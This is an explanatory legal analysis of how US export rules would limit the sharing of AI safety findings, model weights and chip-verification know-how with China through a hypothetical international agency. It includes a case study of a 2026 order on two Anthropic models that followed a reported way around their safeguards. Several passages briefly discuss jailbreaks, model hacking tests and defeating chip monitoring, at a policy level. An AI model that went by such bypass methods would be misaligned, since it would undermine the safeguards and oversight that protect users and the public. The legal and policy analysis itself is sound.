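# How US export controls limit AI safety work with China in an international agency

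## The export rules and the agency they would bind

Several researchers have proposed an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) that would include both the United States and China. Such an agency could do little without the American companies that build many of the most capable AI systems. It would want their safety test results, access to their models, including some unreleased ones, and the time of engineers who understand both. US export law restricts some of this. An American laboratory is generally free to publish a safety finding, but it may need a government licence to explain the unpublished engineering behind that finding to a Chinese official.

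The restriction comes mainly from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technical information. A dual-use item has civilian uses but can also be used by militaries, terrorists or police, or in weapons of mass destruction. No agency of this kind exists yet, so nobody has had to apply the EAR to one. How the rules would apply is clear from their text in some cases and has to be inferred in others.

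### An agency in Vienna

The joint agency considered here is a hypothetical body with the United States and China among its member states, a secretariat in Vienna, and American and Chinese staff. It has four functions. Laboratories and governments send it findings about dangerous abilities in AI models, failed safeguards and better ways of testing, and the secretariat passes these on to the members. Mixed teams of American and Chinese specialists test models together. The agency runs shared computers, built from the kind of chips companies use to train AI, so that its staff don't have to depend on companies' machines. It also sends inspectors into data centres to check which chips are there and how they are being used.

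Export law affects each of these functions differently. Exchanging findings moves information across borders, and joint tests could expose unpublished American software to Chinese nationals. Shared computers need chips that the US government restricts for sale to China. Inspections bring Chinese staff into American buildings and may also place American monitoring equipment in Chinese buildings.

The joint agency is a composite of published proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would start with model evaluations and work up to trial audits and inspections of data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under a US–China executive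 council. A technical body would coordinate verification, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to chips. Scher and colleagues concede that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

### The regulations and who must obey them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the EAR, decides on licences and investigates breaches. Its authority now rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Part 730*, the introduction to the regulations, still names an earlier Act, passed in 1979, that was never permanent. When that Act lapsed, presidents kept the rules in force by executive order under emergency powers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* that the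 2018 Act wrote those powers into a statute of their own.

Congress put some limits on this power. Under the policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, where the Act is now codified, the government is to use export controls only after weighing the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. It may use them to hold back items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, to further US foreign policy, or to meet declared US international obligations. But the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section also gives the President a duty that bears directly on a joint agency. The President must protect American technological advances by prohibiting unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons, particularly where a country may pose a significant threat to national security.

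The export rules bind nearly everyone who might handle the agency's material. The President must control exports by both US and foreign persons, and the statute defines "person" to include governments and their agencies as well as companies and individuals. Holding office therefore does not by itself exempt an American official, although some exemptions exist for official business.

A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee, and the term also covers foreign companies and governments. The U.S. Code expressly includes international organisations. The joint agency would therefore be a foreign person whoever worked for it, even if it moved from Vienna to New York.

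Besides controlling the movement of items, the law restricts what US persons do, wherever they are, in support of such things as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and certain foreign military and intelligence services. An American who joins the secretariat in Vienna remains bound by these restrictions. Under these rules, "US person" includes anyone physically in the United States, so a Chinese inspector visiting a data centre in Virginia would be both a foreign person and a US person.

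The export rules cover voluntary exchanges made for the sake of safety. The U.S. Code directs the President to impose controls without regard to the nature of the transaction, and its examples include a "voluntary decision" and a joint development agreement "or similar collaborative agreement". A laboratory that gives its test results away is in the same legal position as one that sells them. The purpose of the exchange may still matter when BIS decides whether to grant a licence.

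### What counts as an export

The EAR apply to "items", which are commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, whether on paper, in a file or in somebody's head. Much of what the joint agency would want from a laboratory would count as technology or software, if the rules cover it at all.

Exporting an item means sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner. An email to Vienna with a technical report attached can be an export, and so can a laptop in an engineer's hand luggage. Exports can also take place inside the United States, and BIS's examples include demonstrations and oral briefings given to foreign nationals there.

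The detailed rules are in BIS's *Part 734* and depend on what counts as a "release". A person releases technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) through a spoken or written exchange with a foreign person, or by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it. A look at a screen can be enough, but only if it reveals technology or source code. A Chinese evaluator who watches a model answer questions about chemistry may see neither, but showing that evaluator the code that runs the model can be a release. Someone who causes a release by handing over a password or other access information needs the same authorisation as someone who hands over the files.

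The EAR apply to items of US origin wherever they are. If a US laboratory emails a controlled report to the secretariat in Vienna, it exports the report to Austria. If the secretariat then forwards the report to Beijing, that is a "reexport". If it gives the report to another organisation in Vienna, the change of user is an "in-country transfer", which can also need permission. When an item only passes through one country on its way to another, BIS counts the export as one to the final destination, so a report that merely transits Vienna on its way to Beijing is an export to China.

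The rules also cover everything located in the United States, whatever its origin. If the joint agency sent a Chinese-built monitoring device to Texas for repair, sending it back to China would be an export.

Remote use of software is a partial gap in the controls, and it is important for joint testing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes BIS's historical position that no export occurs when a company keeps software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that view, a tester in Vienna could send questions to a model in Oregon without anyone exporting the model. BIS took this position in advisory opinions about commercial and dual-use software, before joint tests of frontier AI were a realistic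 possibility, and a November 2026 rule on advanced computing narrows it.

Only some exports need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. An item is "subject to the EAR" if the regulations cover it, but many such items can go to many countries without an application. BIS says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports and reexports need one. Many items have no entry on the control list. Others have an entry that requires a licence only for a few destinations, or qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. The percentage covers US trade with the whole world, so it is a poor guide to the licence requirements that an agency with Chinese members would face.

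### Penalties

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual can also go to prison for up to 20 years. The section also applies to those who cause, aid, permit or approve a breach, so a manager who signs off on an unlawful briefing could be prosecuted along with the engineer who gives it.

The statute allows civil penalties without proof of wilfulness, so they are the more likely risk for a laboratory that shares something in good faith but misjudges the rules. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure dates from January 2025 and still applies in December 2026. The government normally raises it each year for inflation, but a federal shutdown stopped publication of the October 2025 price index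 used in the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. Findings exchanged for free have no obvious transaction value, so the fixed sum would probably be the limit for each violation, and a long correspondence might contain many violations.

A fine of that size is trivial for a large AI company, but losing the right to export would not be. BIS can bar a violator from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and other businesses may not then take part in such transactions with it. To stop an imminent or continuing breach, BIS can also issue a temporary order of up to 180 days without first hearing the company.

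Enforcement has become much heavier. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. The 2025 total included $95 million from Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to organisations on a US restricted list. The head of BIS enforcement told a congressional committee that the message was "follow the law or be prepared for the consequences" and promised more cases, in testimony published in February (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

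A bill before the U.S. Congress would raise the statutory base for civil fines from $300,000 ($374,474 after inflation adjustments) to $1.2 million, and the alternative limit to four times the value of the transaction. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that legislation to increase fines was still pending in September and that government training and outreach on the rules had slowed. With larger penalties and less official guidance, a company lawyer asked about an unfamiliar kind of disclosure to a joint agency has good reason to advise against it, even where the law would probably allow it.

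### Six questions in order

Someone at a laboratory who has to judge a disclosure to the joint agency can work through the rules in this order:

1. **Is the information covered?** Published material, for instance, lies outside the EAR.
2. **Is there a special order on it?** BIS can write to a single company and require a licence for exports that did not need one before.
3. **What nationality is the recipient?** A release of technology to a Chinese national in California is, under the "deemed export" rule, ordinarily an export to China.
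4. **Whom does the recipient work for?** Organisations on BIS's Entity List may not receive items subject to the EAR without a licence.
5. **Is hardware involved?** Advanced chips, and some of the computing power they supply, have controls of their own.
6. **Does an exemption apply?** If a licence is necessary and no exception fits, the laboratory has to apply for one or keep the information to itself.

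Asking the questions in this order saves work, because the laboratory needs no licence to share information that is outside the EAR, whoever the recipient is. Separate limits on US persons' support for weapons and foreign military or intelligence work still apply. If the EAR covers the information, a reassuring answer to one of the later questions does not settle the others. For example, a Canadian researcher's nationality may raise no difficulty, but their employer may raise a serious one.

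Other laws can stop a disclosure that passes all six tests. The State Department controls weapons and military technical data under its own regulations, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes both systems alongside the BIS controls. US officials who test models for help with nuclear or biological weapons may also produce classified results, and an export licence from BIS would not declassify them. Material coming from China would have to satisfy Chinese law. CSIS notes that China's Export Control Law, in force since 2020, allows Beijing to require licences for unlisted items whose use might endanger national security or national interests, terms that the law leaves largely undefined.

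Company secrecy is a separate limit that depends on the laboratory's own choices and contracts. The EAR can forbid a laboratory to share information but do not require it to share any. A report on how a safeguard failed may also show competitors how the laboratory trained its model, and the laboratory can refuse to send it to Vienna for that reason alone.

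## Which safety information the rules cover

An employee who wants to send information to Vienna first has to check whether the EAR cover it. Some safety information is outside the rules, and most of the rest needs no licence for China unless the recipient or intended use triggers one. The information that does need a licence is narrow in scope, but it includes some material that a safety agency would particularly want.

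### What counts as technology

*Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, a Pentagon technology security office, gives the full EAR definition of technology as information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of an item, or for operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it. Software counts as an item, so unpublished information on how to build an AI model can be technology, as can information on how to build a jet engine.

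The terms "development" and "production" are broad. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from an American physics laboratory, explains that development covers every stage before serial production, including design research, and that production includes testing and quality assurance. The line between developing and producing an AI model is unclear, but this rarely matters because the definition covers both.

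The word "necessary" limits the definition more. Under a note in BIS's *Part 734*, information that doesn't meet the definition of technology falls outside the EAR, except for some unrelated rules on boycotts. A laboratory can therefore share a fact about its model if nobody needs that fact to build, run or repair a model.

A benchmark score is clearly not "technology" under the rules. If a laboratory reports that its model answered 70% of the questions in a virology test correctly, the recipient learns what the model can do but not how to make it. Most incident reports do not contain technology either. A report might say that an AI agent deleted a customer's database and that the company noticed six hours later. It would contain technology if it also explained which part of the training caused the behaviour and what code change stopped it, because that is information for repairing an item.

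Evaluation methods are harder to classify. A test's questions and scoring rules help people measure a model, which they can do without knowing how to build one. But testing is a stage of production, and a developer who relies on a particular test to choose between versions of a model arguably needs it. A cautious lawyer would probably treat a detailed internal testing procedure as technology, but not a description of what the test measures. The classification seldom affects whether a laboratory needs a licence, because the control list has no separate entry for general AI testing methods.

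Unpublished training details are plainly technology. They include the mix of data, the settings of a training run and the rewards a laboratory uses to discourage deception. The source code of a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, is software, so the EAR cover it whether or not it also counts as technology.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the model's design, they make up the working model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology. One could also argue that weights are object code, which is software in a form that a machine runs but people can't easily read. The distinction matters inside the United States, where BIS's *§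 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology to a foreign person as an export but excludes object code. A laboratory that sends unpublished weights abroad exports an item whether they count as technology or object code.

What a model writes can also be technology. Rozenshtein points out that some answers might be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that this theory can't easily justify restricting a whole model, because the answers don't exist yet and BIS doesn't regard potential access as a release. That objection doesn't apply to a transcript. If testers get a model to explain an unpublished way of making a pathogen more stable and attach the answer to their report, the information exists and the recipient can read it, though the testers could still freely share the model's score on the same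 test.

### Published information

Section 734.7 excludes published information from the EAR. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS's examples include subscriptions available to anyone, public libraries, conferences generally open to the interested public, and public websites. A laboratory that posts a technical report on its public website can email it to Beijing without an EAR licence for the report.

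The exclusion also covers open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose trained weights other people can download, run and adapt, as opposed to models they can only access remotely through a company's servers. Weights count as published if anyone can download them and pass them on. Because the exclusion depends on unrestricted dissemination, it is less certain to apply if a developer gives the weights only to approved applicants or if the licence forbids users to redistribute them.

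Wide use of a closed model doesn't publish its weights. The Harvard Law Review essay on a June 2026 order restricting two of Anthropic's models suggests that the company could plausibly invoke the exclusion in section 734.7, which covers widely disseminated software. But the public received only the models' answers, so the exclusion fits those much better than it fits the weights.

Similarly, on the ordinary reading of section 734.7, a laboratory does not publish a report by uploading it to a closed international agency's website that only member governments can read. Even if a hundred governments join, the public can't get the report, and the agency's confidentiality rules restrict what the members may do with it. A closed workshop in Vienna would not count as publication either, however many specialists attended.

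The rules exclude published information, so the laboratory could publish the report first and then send it to the agency. It could do this with a new way of measuring whether a model hides its abilities, for example, but it would be dangerous to publish a working method of getting past the safeguards on a model that millions of people are using. A confidential channel would be mainly for findings that are dangerous to publish, and the exclusion doesn't cover them while they remain unpublished.

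A manuscript, dataset or algorithm already counts as published when its owner submits it to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, or the organisers of an open conference, provided the owner intends to make it publicly available if it is accepted. An American engineer can therefore send a Chinese co-author a draft containing unpublished technical details. The same draft would not count as published if the engineer sent it for the secretariat's confidential files.

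Some encryption software is an exception to the exclusion and remains subject to the EAR after publication unless its source code meets separate conditions. Posting code online may therefore not be enough to exempt tools that let outsiders test a model while keeping its weights encrypted.

Part 734 excludes several other kinds of information from the EAR, though none lets a closed agency share much. It excludes material in open patents and some work on technical standards, which a later section discusses. It also excludes teaching in a catalogue course at an academic institution. A university could teach Chinese students how to evaluate models in such a course, but a private training week at the secretariat would not qualify. Non-proprietary descriptions of systems are also excluded. This probably helps with general accounts of how a safeguard works, though a laboratory would have to leave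 out the proprietary details that often make such accounts useful to engineers.

### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 excludes from the rules technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research at both companies and universities can qualify.

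The exclusion lets researchers talk to one another before they publish, so an American and a Chinese scientist developing an open method for detecting deception in AI models can exchange results as they work. But the exclusion covers the results of the research, not all the information used to produce them. If a laboratory gives the team confidential training details for the research, those details remain subject to the EAR even if the team publishes all its results.

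A laboratory can lose the exclusion by restricting publication. If it begins a project intending to publish and then decides that the results are too dangerous or too valuable to release, the technology is subject to the EAR from that decision onwards. The results qualify for the exclusion again once all the restrictions have expired or been removed.

Research reviewed before publication can keep the section 734.8 exclusion only if the review is limited. A sponsor may check a paper solely to make sure that it doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. Reviewers may also check that publication won't compromise patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay. If a sponsor can withhold the results for other reasons, the researchers aren't free to publish and the exclusion doesn't apply.

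An agency that funds safety research would have good reason to read papers before release and hold back dangerous details, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards. But if its grant agreement let it withhold such details, the researchers' results would probably be subject to the EAR from the start, even if the agency never used that power. The agreement could more safely require researchers to consider the agency's comments while leaving them free to publish whatever they liked.

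Section 734.8 makes allowances for review by the US government that it doesn't make for review by an international body. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can go through their institution's own review system without losing the exclusion. Other researchers can also keep it if they voluntarily submit work to the US government, as long as they then release the work in line with the review and any resulting controls. American researchers who wanted a paper checked for dangerous biology would therefore face less legal risk in asking the US government than in asking an international agency.

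### The control number for model weights

Once a laboratory knows that the EAR cover an item, it has to classify the item. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes the control list as ten categories, each divided into five groups. The first digit of a control number gives the category and the letter gives the group. In 4E091, the number that BIS created for AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

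That entry came from BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, puts this threshold at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. It also quotes the entry's express exemption for published weights, and argues that this and other exemptions made the control largely symbolic.

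BIS chose to control the weights because they can be much harder to reproduce than a model's basic design and supporting code. Developers often publish the design and code, and others can sometimes work them out from the finished product, but training a new set of weights takes large clusters of advanced chips. BIS required a licence to export the covered weights to any recipient in any country, partly to keep the most advanced models from China and the other countries in Country Group D:5.

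Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to comply. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

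Entry 4E091 formally remained in the regulations after the announcement, although some commentary from June 2026, including the Harvard Law Review essay, treats the rule as already rescinded. BIS removed the entry with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. For about eighteen months, American companies were formally subject to a licence requirement that the government had said it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity in that period about parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had restated older guidance.

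The November rule tightened controls on chips and data centres, but Morrison Foerster's list of the changes includes no replacement entry for weights. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

### Where weights and safety code stand now

Under section 734.3(c), items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry on the control list are classified as EAR99. With 4E091 gone, unpublished model weights fall into this class unless another entry describes them. The same is true of most unpublished safety code, evaluation software and training details. This conclusion is inferred from the structure of the regulations. A model built for a specialised military or hacking purpose could fall under a different entry.

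EAR99 items generally need no licence for China if no restricted party or restricted use is involved. For an item with a control number, the licence requirement usually depends on the reasons for control in its entry, which BIS matches against the destination country. An EAR99 item has no such entry. The United States has an arms embargo on China, but not a general trade embargo like the one on Cuba. An American laboratory could therefore email the source code of an ordinary safeguard to a Chinese university without a licence, if the university was not on the Entity List and the laboratory had no reason to expect a prohibited use.

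The same reasoning applies to the weights of the most capable closed models. Under the list-based rules, an American company needs a licence to explain the design of an advanced AI chip to a Chinese engineer, but not to send that engineer the weights of a model that runs on it. Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep those weights secret, and BIS can also intervene quickly, as it did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

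Restrictions on recipients and uses still apply to EAR99 items. A laboratory needs a licence if it knows that a Chinese military-intelligence body will use its safety code, or that the code will support certain weapons work. BIS can also place an unlisted item under a temporary control number, in the 0Y521 series, while it decides on a permanent classification. It did this in January 2020 with software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

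A laboratory that is unsure can ask BIS to classify an item or give an advisory opinion, but under section 734.3(d) nobody may rely on either as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR. If BIS classified a laboratory's testing manual as EAR99, that would identify the class for any technology in the manual but would not establish that the manual contained any.

### Chip designs and dangerous test results

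Chip design technology has its own entries on the control list, and it would come up if the joint agency tried to verify how its members use AI chips. Under some proposals, a chip would report its location or record the work it has done. Chinese specialists would want to know how such a mechanism works and how someone might defeat it, so that they could judge whether to trust it. An American chip engineer who answered in detail could be releasing controlled technology.

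Advanced AI chips have the control number 3A090, and computers containing them have 4A090. The associated technology generally comes under 3E001 for chips and 4E001 for computers. Exporters need a licence to send either to China. The November rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for advanced computing items and restored the earlier requirements for China and several other groups of countries.

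These entries cover only some of what an engineer might say about a chip. An older set of BIS answers, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, explains that the list controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that it is responsible for the features or performance that put the item on the list. The unpublished circuit layout that makes a particular chip fast enough to need a licence would qualify, but a general explanation of how AI chips multiply numbers would not. The design of a separate security feature is less clear, and would depend on how closely the feature was tied to the controlled parts of the chip.

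BIS also reads "use" narrowly. According to the same answers, information is "use" technology only if it covers all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. An inspector who learns how to switch on a server and read its activity log has not received "use" technology. The instructions may still meet the wider definition of technology, but they would not fall under an entry that controls only "use" technology.

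Results from tests of dangerous abilities can fall under different parts of the list. Category 1 covers chemicals, microorganisms and toxins, and the United States coordinates many of these controls through the Australia Group, an association of governments that restrict exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. China is not on BIS's list of members. If a model gives testers unpublished information required to produce a listed pathogen, sending a transcript of its answer to China will probably require a licence. If the model only repeats a published paper, the information is outside the EAR, though there may still be good reasons not to circulate a convenient summary.

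The joint agency might try to avoid these problems by having the secretariat write its own reports. Material written in Austria can fall outside the EAR if it contains only a small share of controlled US technology. For China the limit is generally 25% of the report's value, and the agency would first have to file a one-time report with BIS explaining its calculation. Technology counts towards the limit only if it would need a licence for the destination, so EAR99 safety information would not count. This exemption is little help with the most sensitive material, because it is hard to put a price on a paragraph in a safety report, and including any amount of some encryption technology keeps a report under the EAR.

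### Hacking tools and vulnerability reports

Tests of a model's hacking abilities can produce material that the EAR treat as sensitive in its own right. In October 2021 BIS announced controls connected with "intrusion software" that took effect in March 2022. The rule defines intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

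The 2021 rule controlled software for generating, directing or delivering intrusion software, under 4D004, and technology for developing intrusion software, under 4E001. Exporting either to China ordinarily requires a licence. The rule did not list intrusion software itself. A test system that automatically delivers a model's attacks to a practice network might fall under 4D004. A general-purpose AI model probably doesn't, even if it can write such attacks, because the entry covers software specially designed or modified for the purpose.

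The technology controls in 4E001, as BIS adopted them in 2021, do not apply to two defensive activities, "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a weakness, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. The purpose must be to resolve the weakness. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

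If an American laboratory's model finds a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals use, the exception lets the laboratory explain the flaw to the Chinese company that maintains the software, including technical details that 4E001 would otherwise control. Sending the same details to every government in the joint agency is harder to justify, because most of them would have no part in the repair. The agency would have a stronger case if its founding agreement made it responsible for coordinating repairs and it passed each report only to those who needed it.

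The exception covers only technology, so it does not cover tools controlled under 4D004. A laboratory might be free to describe how an attack works but still need permission to send the program that delivers it. A separate licence exception covers some exports of cybersecurity tools, but it limits exports to government recipients.

Most reports of "jailbreaks", which get a model to ignore its safeguards, probably do not need the exception. A jailbreak is often just a text prompt, which would be hard to classify as intrusion software. The model's reply may be more sensitive, but a laboratory could send the agency the prompt and a description of the result, and leave out any working attack code.

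The following table shows how the rules probably apply to information sent from an American laboratory to a recipient in China. It assumes that no restricted party, prohibited use or special BIS order is involved, and that the information is unclassified and unpublished unless noted otherwise.

| Information | Do the EAR cover it? | Probable class | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety report, or weights anyone may download and share | No | None | No |
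| Results of fundamental research that the team is free to publish and intends to publish | No | None | No |
| Benchmark score | No | None | No |
| Incident report without engineering details | No | None | No |
| Evaluation method | Unsettled | EAR99 if covered | No |
| Engineering explanation of a failure, or training details | Yes | EAR99 | No |
| Source code of a safeguard | Yes | Usually EAR99; encryption code may have its own entry | Not if EAR99 |
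| Closed model weights | Yes | EAR99, now that 4E091 is gone | No |
| Test transcript with information required to produce a listed pathogen | Probably | A technology entry in Category 1 | Yes |
| Design technology for advanced AI chips | Yes | 3E001 or 4E001 | Yes |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Yes | 4E001 | Yes, except for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |
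| Software specially designed to generate or deliver intrusion software | Yes | 4D004 | Yes, unless a licence exception applies |

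## When the government controls one model: the June 2026 order to Anthropic

BIS can stop a laboratory from sending an item to China without a licence even if the control list doesn't require one. It does this by writing to an individual company to inform it that specified exports now need a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed letter". In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to stop foreigners from using two AI models made by Anthropic, a company in San Francisco. No joint US–Chinese test of an unreleased model has shown how the export rules would apply, so this order is the closest available guide to how the government might treat one.

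### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered every country and every foreign person inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which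 carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the demand for an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants for a particular transaction. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

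The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use them.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. An annex lists the partners, according to the passage quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The second letter did not mention Fable 5 (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). For four days, the partners'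 foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence, while Fable 5, which has more safeguards, still required one.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to other US and foreign partners, so the government kept an informal say in who received the model even after the licence requirement ended.

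At the time, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It promised US agencies early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways around the safeguards and to set aside computing power for government research.

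The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's statement describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and does not call them licence conditions. Breaking a commitment would not clearly violate export law, although Commerce could respond with another letter.

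### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the 2018 Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specified exports when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

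Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, including items not on the control list. This matters for safety work because most unpublished safety code and training details are in the residual class EAR99 and ordinarily need no licence for China. BIS could send one laboratory a letter requiring a licence for them, but it could not use section 744.22(b) to restrict a published report, which is outside the EAR.

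The government argued that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. Mayer Brown's lawyers criticize other parts of the order but accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts.

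Anthropic replied that other companies' models already offered the abilities that had alarmed the government. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, calls this an incremental-risk argument, which holds that controls should apply only where a model adds to what an adversary could already do. The alternative is to control any model that has a sensitive ability, even if other models on the market have it too. Hoefer takes that approach seriously because a government can't recall an ability once it has spread, and it may be too late to act by the time officials can prove that a model offers something new. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this approach could place export controls on most of the models a joint agency would test.

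The order's worldwide scope is harder to justify under section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and the British government. Commerce could answer that diversion often runs through third countries, and that a Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to register under their own name. Even so, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use.

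In an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If the process was mandatory and Commerce skipped it, the order would have to rest on section 744.22 alone. The members also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement, who would decide, and whether other AI developers had received similar letters.

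It is also not entirely clear what item the order controlled. Commerce had put model weights on the control list in January 2025 but later chose not to enforce that entry. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as technology, and the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition of technology does mention "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, and its drafters almost certainly did not have systems like Fable 5 in mind.

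### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Both provisions apply only if something is exported. As Reddie explains, companies such as Anthropic typically keep their models on servers in the United States, and foreign customers send questions and receive answers. The weights don't leave the country. If remote use is not an export, reexport or transfer, a licence requirement for exports doesn't apply to it.

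BIS had taken that view of other software for years, provided the user received no technology or source code. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Mayer Brown also cites an opinion from 2011. It notes that all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and that companies across the industry had relied on them.

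The government's best reply is probably that a frontier model differs from the software in those opinions. An engineer who runs a hosted design program mostly gets back calculations on their own data, while a user of Mythos 5 might get back a working method of attack that they could not have devised. Some such answers could be controlled technology. Mayer Brown offers a similar, narrower reading of the order, in which BIS was concerned about the models' offensive output and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

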